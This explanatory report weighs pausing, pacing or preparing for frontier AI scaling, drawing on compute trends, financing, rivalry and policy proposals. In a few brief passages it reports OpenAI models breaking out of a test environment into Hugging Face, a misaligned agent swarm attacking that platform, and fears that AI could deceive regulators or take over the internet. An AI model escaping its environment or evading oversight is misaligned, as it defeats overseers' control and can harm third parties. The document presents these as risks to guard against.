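# Pausing frontier AI scaling or preparing for it: feasibility and usefulness

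## What a pause, a slowdown and preparedness mean

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. A few companies build such models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States and a handful of developers in China. They have made each generation more capable largely by using more computing power. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, including some at those companies, have argued that capability is rising faster than anyone's ability to control it. Some want to halt the rise for a while, some want to slow it, and others think neither is possible and that the effort should go into preparing. Each proposal acts on a different stage of producing a model.

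### How companies make a frontier model

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of multiplications at the same time. NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second at the precision common in training. Companies now use many kinds of chip, so analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same capacity. A cluster is a group of thousands or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, connected by a network fast enough for them all to work on one job.

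That job is training. The model starts as a huge formula with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The cluster feeds it text in small pieces (tokens), the model guesses the next token, and the training program measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Repeating this over trillions of tokens is called pretraining. Developers then train the model further by rewarding it for helpful answers or for finishing tasks that a computer can check, such as making a program pass its tests. The result is a file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Running a finished model to serve users is called inference, and for the most part the same chips can do both training and inference.

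Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. If an H100 sustains 40% of its peak speed, one chip would take about 475 years to do this, and 10,000 chips would take about 17 days. This is why frontier training needs a large cluster, and why would-be regulators look at clusters first.

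Scaling means raising a model's capability with more computing power, data and training time. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, describes it as a way "to turn energy into compute, and compute into intelligence" in a comment attached to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of AI companies. Capability has risen with training compute with unusual regularity. In 2020 a group of researchers, among them Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who later helped found Anthropic, trained many language models of different sizes and found that the average prediction error fell along a smooth curve, roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. On that curve, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute. These small reductions matter because the errors that remain are the hard ones.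 A model that predicts the next line of a proof or a program well must have picked up something about mathematics or programming. Companies can use the curve to predict that the error will keep falling, though not which skills will appear at which size, and that has been enough to justify building the next computing cluster.

Capability depends on algorithms as well as compute. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, and AI models increasingly help to find them. Automated AI R&D is the use of AI models to do the research that produces the next models. Its extreme form is full recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines as a system being able to design and develop its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. Automated research runs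 on inference and many small experiments, so a rule that stopped only the largest training runs would let much of it continue.

### Pause, pacing, preparedness

A pause is a temporary halt to raising frontier capability. Pacing means deliberately slowing that rise without halting it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive and an advocate of pacing, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Preparedness covers the measures that reduce the harm from advanced AI when it arrives: safeguards in the models, monitoring, defences against attacks that AI makes easier, emergency plans, and governments with enough staff and knowledge to act.

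People who support a pause, a slowdown or preparedness usually also want some of another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested pacing so that society has time to "harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This makes the slowdown a means to preparedness. People disagree about which approach to rely on and what each would require. *Deconfusing Pauses*, a 2024 forum post, argued that ordinary regulation and economic measures could slow development without international consensus, but that a long-term moratorium would need cooperation on an unprecedented scale.

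### Who stops, what stops, and until when

A company can pause by itself. Anthropic did something similar in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes two kinds of one-company pause in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). In one, which he calls "burning a lead", the company uses the months by which it is ahead to work on safety, so the pause can last only as long as the lead. In the other, the company drops out of the race and accepts that others will pass it. Anthropic had warned in June that a one-company pause would be easier to arrange but would mainly change who leads (The Irish Times, 2026, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*).

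A national law can hold every company in a country to the same rule at the same time, and Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about that, but it doesn't bind foreign developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop on the same terms, and each to be able to verify that the others have stopped. Verification here means any method parties to an agreement use to check that the others comply, from counting chips to placing inspectors in data centres.

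The narrowest kind of halt covers only training runs above some amount of compute. Smaller models, new uses of existing models and most academic work carry on. A much wider halt, on all capability research, would also cover algorithms and automated R&D. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants something close to this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026): a pause in AI R&D as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. The wider halt would prevent automated research from advancing capabilities while large training runs are stopped, but it is harder to police. Carlsmith points out that algorithmic research is more difficult to monitor than access to chips, and that better algorithms make any compute that escapes the rules more powerful.

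A government or a company can also hold back only a model's release. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Holding back release keeps a model away from people who would misuse it, but doesn't stop the model from causing harm from inside its developer's systems, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face.

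A pause can last for a fixed term or until a condition is met. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called for a pause of at least six months. A 2025 statement from the same non-profit called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". A condition ties the halt to its purpose, but somebody has to judge when it is met, and a strict enough condition may never be. Carlsmith calls halting progress "red-lighting" and approving the next step "green-lighting". Carlsmith doubts that a single pause followed by an unrestrained race is the right model, and would prefer standing rules requiring developers to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability before going on to the next.

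### Three senses of "feasible"

People who call a pause infeasible may mean that it is technically impossible, politically unobtainable or strategically unstable. A pause is technically possible if the means exist to carry it out and catch cheating, which requires being able to locate the chips, tell a large training run from ordinary inference, and notice a hidden cluster. It is politically obtainable if the people with the power to order it or agree to it would do so. It is strategically stable if, once it has begun, the parties still prefer keeping to it over breaking it.

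A pause can be feasible in one sense but not in another. A company can technically stop its own training tomorrow, and its board may well agree, but it will come under pressure to resume as rivals catch up. An agreement between governments might hold well once in place, but they might never sign it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason it gives is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Better inspection technology would only partly address that strategic worry.

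The AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, though many people describe it as one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so restraint always collapses without outside enforcement. Carlsmith uses invented numbers to show how restraint could instead be stable. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country rushes to superintelligence and gets there first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have reason to rush too, since winning would lower the risk and leave you in charge. If the rival is holding back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, which few benefits would justify. Either racing or restraint can then be stable, depending largely on what each side expects of the other. The argument fails for a government that does not believe in the danger, because it would race in any case.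 Whether a pause is stable therefore depends partly on what governments believe about the risk.

### From a six-month pause to tools for pacing

The idea reached the wider public on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange it quickly. The labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter expressly exempted AI development in general. It also called for measures that would now count as preparedness, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. More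 than 31,000 people signed the letter, but no leading developer paused.

That September the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, held a debate on the proposal. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023) recounts that the participants all thought AI dangerous, and many had signed the letter, but they could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible or whether it would help. The organisers found nobody to defend the six-month version. Companies would probably spend longer than that preparing their next big training run, so the halt might stop nothing. It might also do harm, because the most careful companies would be the most likely to comply, and because it might create a compute overhang, in which chips keep improving and accumulating during the pause and developers can use them all at once when it ends, causing a sudden jump instead of gradual progress.

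Alexander sorted the positions people did defend into several plans. A "surgical" pause would come just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the best models to study, and would last no longer than the lead over less careful rivals. However, people may not recognise that moment or know how large the lead is. David Manheim favoured a "regulatory" pause, which would halt frontier development until an agency comparable to the US drug regulator could vet new models. Those who expected AI systems to deceive any such regulator wanted a total stop. Nora Belrose opposed any pause, predicting that it would drive research to less careful countries and cause the overhang when it broke down. Holly Elmore, who led protests for a pause, later objected that Alexander had categorised the positions the way opponents of a pause would, since most people asking for a pause meant a long one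 from the start.

Manheim concluded that the differences were almost entirely about predictions, not values. People who expected alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) to go well opposed a pause, and those who expected it to go badly mostly wanted one. If that is right, evidence should be able to change their minds.

*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capability might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated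 AI development".

Nolan noted that the employees do not ask any company to slow down now. The text contains no compute threshold, no date, no trigger for using the tools and no promise by any employer. It is aimed at automated AI development rather than AI as a whole. It does not rule out a halt, since tools that can slow frontier development might also stop it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one later. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", while Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort must be international and that a bad implementation could make things worse. The 2023 signatories wanted a verifiable halt when nobody had a way to verify one, whereas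 the employees want the means built first and the decision to use them left for later.

People now take four competing positions on frontier scaling. Some think money and rivalry will keep it going whatever agreements are signed. Others, often for that reason, would put preparedness first. Lifland and others would stop frontier development and restart it only under an agreement or if negotiation failed. Amodei and others would slow it without stopping it. They disagree on five questions: whether one company or country can hold back while its rivals advance, whether anyone could verify an international halt, whether governments would order or agree to one, whether a delay lowers the risk or only postpones it, and whether preparedness can keep up with capability.

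## The case that scaling will not be halted

The prediction that nobody will halt scaling rests on a chain of claims:

1. More compute makes models more capable.
2. More capable models earn their developers revenue and give the countries that host them power.
3. Well-funded companies have therefore committed the money for much bigger clusters.
4. None of them will stop while rivals carry on.
5. So there will be no halt.

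The figures mostly support the claims about capability, revenue and spending. The conclusion that scaling will not be halted is weaker, because governments sometimes stop large, profitable activities.

### What the compute has bought

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, power and money behind AI, reports in *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, roughly 10,000-fold in total. Developers achieved this by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. The cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year.

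The largest known training run produced GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data, using Epoch's database, puts its training compute at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI pretrained it on more than 100,000 AI chips at the Stargate data centre in Texas, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026).

On paper, the record for training compute has fallen behind the trend. Before Astra, the record holder was Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025, which Epoch AI put at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied that by more than six over the next fourteen months, but Astra less than doubled it. Secrecy may explain part of the gap, since about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. But developers have also been using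 compute for purposes other than larger training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written before GPT-6, describes companies using a great deal of it on experiments to find better training recipes. It adds that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

Capability kept rising anyway. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single score, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Models without that feature improved by 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. So compute does increase capability, but much of the increase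 comes through experiments and better methods, and the size of a developer's biggest run is a poor guide to how much capability it has gained.

### Where the money comes from and where it goes

Customers have paid for the improvement. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $47 billion, up from roughly $9 billion when the year began, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The combined figure for Anthropic and OpenAI rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer, according to *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of investor Nathan Benaich's annual report.

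The political and military power that AI could bring is harder to quantify. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), argues that the countries hosting the buildout will shape who controls AI and how people use it. It also argues that if authoritarian states pulled ahead, they would gain the means for repression at home and military dominance abroad. A government that believes this will want clusters on its soil regardless of how much money they make.

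The biggest American technology companies are expected to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP, and companies and governments worldwide are expected to spend almost $1 trillion. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

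This money has bought a lot of hardware. According to Epoch's November figures, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and companies can build a gigawatt data centre, which uses as much electricity as roughly a million American homes, in about two years. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If its chips sustain 40% of their peak speed, Colossus 2 could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in about 18 days, and a nine-month run there would use about 15 times as much compute as the original. SpaceXAI may never devote the whole site to one run, but the hardware for a much larger run already exists, and a ban on new data centres would not remove it.

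Long contracts tie other companies to the buildout. Epoch traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. A special-purpose company borrows $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which produces the chips for Google, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres for the chips, and Google has promised to step in if the tenant, the cloud company Fluidstack, stops paying rent. A halt that cut off Anthropic's revenue would therefore also hurt the lenders, Broadcom and Google, giving them all reason to lobby against it.

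However, an early halt would leave part of the committed chip financing unspent, because the lenders release it in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion due to be released by summer 2027. The same is true of much larger sums due later, such as the $750 billion compute bill that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports from Anthropic's draft filing for a public share sale.

Builders are in a hurry because delays are expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt American data centre, which at current prices earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Starting a year late would cost the owner about $543 million, a bigger loss than if the electricity price doubled, but only about 5.5% of the site's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. They caution that the model is tentative because much of the relevant data is private. Taken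 at face value, it suggests that investors would hate a year's delay but survive it. Owners whose chips had already arrived and sat idle would fare worse, because new chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year and the old ones lose value accordingly.

### Rivalry, and Amodei's case against a pause

A developer that gets a data centre running sooner can train and experiment more. Better models bring in customers and help build the next generation. A developer that stops scaling gives up these advantages, and its chips may go to a competitor. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

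Countries also compete to host data centers. In the Carnegie model, the United States and the United Arab Emirates are the most attractive of ten countries to build in, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A national moratorium on construction would probably send some investment abroad.

Amodei's argument against a pause relies on rivalry but not on money. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must be kept from building AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Amodei added that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop".

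Only the worry about authoritarian states bears on whether a pause is feasible. It counts against a pause that those states do not join, but much less against one that China joined and the United States could verify. The benefits of AI are a reason not to want even a temporary pause. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a pause delayed cures by even a few years, they would come too late for some patients.

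Supporters of a halt are most likely to dispute the belief that developers can build AI safely, and they can cite Amodei's own warnings. Amodei wrote in the September essay that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet if it was as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face and more capable. Amodei proposes slowing down in response. A pause made little sense in 2023, Amodei argues, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. With current models, Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic has since delayed its own next model. Amodei therefore accepts that a leading company can give up some speed, and rejects only a full stop. A full stop would threaten Anthropic's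 billions in revenue and leases, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but doesn't make it wrong.

### Limits on the trend that need no halt

The leading developers' compute may start growing more slowly without anyone halting it. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. Much of the rest probably runs smaller developers' models or systems such as Instagram's recommendation algorithms. The leading developers have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025.

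Suppose a developer has 10% of the world's compute, and its compute grows fivefold each year while the world's grows 2.5-fold. Its share would double every year, to 20% after one year, 40% after two and 80% after three, and would reach 100% after log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 years. After that, its compute could grow no faster than the world's.

The example is crude because the 5 describes single training runs rather than all the computing a developer uses, and the 2.5 describes chip sales rather than total capacity. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson reports that the total computing capacity of all AI chips has grown faster, about 3.3 times a year since 2022, partly because sales surged in 2023. With 3.3 in place of 2.5, the developer needs about 5.5 years. In Epoch's own illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's capacity and use about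 80% within five years, because their computing grows 4 times a year and the world's grows 3 times. Different assumptions move the date by a few years, but no developer's computing can grow faster than the world's indefinitely.

Developers can delay the limit for a while by devoting more of their compute to one run or by making the run longer. Epoch AI found that frontier runs have lengthened about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth doing, because a developer would do better to start later with improved hardware and algorithms. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. If runs then stop lengthening, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers add chips faster.

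Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their share can keep growing at the old pace only if companies build much more of it. Epoch calculates that 4-fold growth would then require investment to more than double every year. Investment of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of the world's yearly output, would have to exceed $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks this is possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. But it does not expect progress to stop, since companies with flat budgets would still add chips every year and could keep training new models.

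The claim that nobody will halt scaling can therefore only mean that companies will keep training larger models, at a pace that depends more and more on how fast factories produce chips. It can't mean that the current trend will continue.

### From "large" to "unstoppable"

Spending of $670 billion a year would make a halt expensive, but it does not by itself prevent an authority from ordering one. In November 2026, Belgian authorities made Google stop work on a nearly finished data centre at Farciennes because it had lost its amended permit (Linford, 2026, *Belgium halts Google's data center as permits reshape AI*, citing the Guardian). This planning dispute affected one building, and Google may yet get a new permit or build elsewhere, so the case is poor evidence that a worldwide halt is possible. But the money Google had already spent did not protect the project from an authority with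 legal power over it. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under US export controls showed that revenue doesn't guarantee protection either.

According to the sunk-capital argument, companies that have paid for enormous clusters cannot afford to let them stand idle. They have reason to keep the clusters running because the clusters could still earn a lot and their owners still owe a lot, not because of the money already spent. The reply is that a halt to frontier training would not leave the clusters idle, because companies could still use chips barred from training to serve customers.

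There seems to be enough demand to keep the chips busy. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens from AI models was growing roughly 10-fold a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing only 3.4-fold. The price of an hour of chip time had already risen by about 30% that year. Developers also routinely move chips between training models and serving customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a source who said Anthropic schedules its training around the hours when customers are busiest.

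Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the compute of the five leading developers at about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and says that OpenAI used about half of its own for inference and half for research and development. If the other four did the same, stopping all research and training would free roughly 3 million H100-equivalents for customers. The world's installed compute was about 16 million H100-equivalents at the time and was growing by about 3 million every two months or so.

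The reply works less well for future investment. Epoch calls its demand estimates highly uncertain, and supply may be catching up. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power. Demand also depends partly on models getting better. If capability stood still, people would find fewer new uses for AI, and the leading developers would lose the premium they charge as others caught up. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, only four months behind the best closed ones. Inference could probably pay for most of the chips already installed, but it would be hard to justify doubling the buildout again on that basis. Those who have invested in the industry's growth have the most to lose from a halt, and they would fight it even if every existing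 chip stayed in use.

The argument from competition is harder to answer, because each company has a reason to continue unless its rivals stop as well. A joint halt is conceivable because so few companies are involved. The seven largest training runs in Epoch's database all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, though Anthropic may belong on the list too, since some figures are missing. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A government that wanted to stop frontier training would have to deal with perhaps half a dozen companies, whose largest sites are also the easiest for inspectors to find. Thousands of small producers would be much harder to stop, even if they had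 little money.

The advantage of having few companies to regulate is shrinking, because a limit at any fixed amount of compute will apply to more of them every year. Epoch AI counts xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2023 open letter would have made GPT-4 the ceiling. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by December 2025, the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs of that size every month. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Governments could raise the limit to keep the number of companies small, but they would then be permitting models they had earlier thought too dangerous to build.

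## The case for putting preparedness first

If companies will carry out the largest training runs whatever anyone does, trying to prevent them wastes effort that could go into preparing hospitals, power grids and governments for the results. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues gave an early version of this argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They wrote that controlling which AI systems people develop becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Supporters add that preparation is useful even if the worst fears are wrong, because secure software and good warning of epidemics benefit a country anyway.

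The argument depends on how much harm readiness can prevent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a halt, and some amount of campaigning would raise it to 6%. The campaign would reduce expected harm by 1% of the harm that the training runs would do to an unprepared world. The same effort spent on readiness helps only if the runs go ahead, which is 95% of the time, so it does more good if it cuts the harm in those cases by more than about 1.05%. That looks easy if most of the harm would come from criminals using AI, but it may be impossible if most would come from AI systems that escape human control and readiness does almost nothing to stop them.

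### A few months to prepare

The cost of training the best model rises every year, but the cost of matching any given level of capability falls fast. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that a rule aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, therefore has to cover more people and smaller computers every year, whereas a rule aimed at the frontier has to cover only the few largest clusters. She compares controlling a fixed capability to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land.

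Toner would instead use the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and its becoming cheap and widely available. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can build the newest models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power and water companies rework their security. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while. Better forecasting also helps by letting defenders start before the capability arrives.

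In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese and open-weight models were about eight months behind the frontier. In June, Epoch AI had put the best open-weight models only four months behind. The institute expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which left about four months to prepare. It also estimated that AI's hacking ability doubles roughly every five months. At that rate, by the time followers matched today's frontier models in eight months, the newest ones would be about three times as capable at hacking (2^(8/5) ≈ 3), and defenders would already have to deal with those.

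Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from a more sceptical view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did, at the pace organisations can adopt it, and they reject the idea that superintelligence is imminent. They favour resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm, over nonproliferation, which uses licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models to limit who can obtain powerful AI.

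Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation relies on one barrier. The methods for training capable models are widely known and keep getting cheaper, so governments would have to enforce that barrier more and more harshly. If somebody leaked a model's weights, a society that had relied on secrecy would have little else to protect it. They would put the main defences at the points attackers target. A request for help writing a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but a mail filter can check incoming messages for suspicious patterns.

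They sort resilience policies into four groups and call three of them "no regret", because they would help whatever AI turns out to be:

- protecting institutions such as the free press
- building up research, transparency and technical expertise in government
- direct measures such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers

The fourth group of policies includes releasing open models and spreading power among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously.

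The two returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They now estimated that restriction can keep a dangerous capability from the public for a few months at most. They accept some short-term restriction, because evaluating models before release could give defenders a head start. Their main precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. It has outperformed people for years and anyone could download it, yet it became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. They concede that earlier transitions were rough and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

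The precedent is less reassuring for biology. According to the Institute for Progress, attackers mainly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories and equipment, which take time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that attackers also need materials and equipment, so screening purchases can stop them regardless of what they have learned from a model.

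This is a stronger argument against restricting access than against stopping frontier training. If nobody trains a more capable model, there are no new capabilities to spread, although followers would still catch up with the existing frontier and could then pass it. Toner says the argument does not cover rules aimed at the frontier, and thinks chip export controls are much more realistic for that purpose.

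Preparedness also demands a lot of governments. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is bad at all this. If a pause is dismissed as politically unobtainable, preparedness should be judged by the same standard. However, even a partial preparedness programme helps. A city that secures its water system is safer even if the next city does nothing, whereas a pause that one leading developer ignores may achieve very little.

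### The Institute for Progress plan

The most detailed plan is *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, which the Institute for Progress published in August 2026 in response to *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by AI company employees. It assesses three claims it attributes to the statement: that companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to "pace" is a good response.

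The claim about automation has the most evidence. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling about every seven months. On an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. In a simple forecast, the evaluation group METR predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032.

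It is less clear whether automation will make capability rise faster. Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, and the Institute for Progress acknowledges that full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report on an expert workshop, reports that some observers expect rapid acceleration and weaker human control, while others see AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

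The institute considers three dangers plausible but hard to measure: new means of attack could arrive faster than defences, developers could lose control of their models, and one company could have far more capable AI than anyone else. It calls "pacing" a vague term and warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures. But if the dangers become real and nobody has a plan, it expects the public to demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centres.

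The institute proposes an if-then rule. Officials and companies would work out in advance which kinds of automated R&D are too dangerous and set thresholds for them. A threshold could be, for example, an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system, or designing an effective biological weapon that someone could make cheaply with equipment on the open market. If a model crossed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move chips and researchers from the dangerous work to serving customers, building new applications, and making automated research safer or society more resilient. No chips would have to sit idle, and the institute thinks capability could still rise much faster than it does today.

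The rule would cost companies much less than a halt, but it amounts to conditional pacing, because moving enough resources out of frontier research would still slow progress at the frontier. The size of the slowdown would depend on the thresholds and incentives, which the institute does not specify. Crossing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of a shift, and the institute does not ask anyone to commit to a shift in advance. It mainly wants officials and companies to plan the decision before they face it.

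No model may ever cross such a threshold, so the institute recommends only measures that meet five criteria for now. They should:

1. apply only to AI development that could cause serious, irreversible harm
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks never appear
4. avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage
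5. avoid creating a regulator whose powers somebody is likely to misuse

A summary on the blog Noahpinion accordingly has the title *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The recommendations fall into seven areas.

| Area | Number | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Companies publish data on automated R&D; Congress requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers |
| Government capacity | 3 | More money for the US standards centre; clear roles for agencies; better intelligence on foreign AI |
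| Risk-management strategy | 1 | The standards centre drafts if-then guidelines |
| Verification technology | 6 | A consortium with industry, test hardware, prizes and a fully verifiable data centre |
| Resilience | 2 | Defences against cyber and biological attacks |
| A longer US lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment; protection of model weights; more electricity and data centres |
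| International cooperation | 2 | Work on guidelines and verification with China and other countries |

The standards centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main hub for expertise on frontier AI. Its operating budget is only $15 million, according to an Institute for Progress article on American readiness. The plan would give it at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, some of whom would be placed inside AI companies. The biggest American technology companies spend nearly $84 million on computing clusters every hour.

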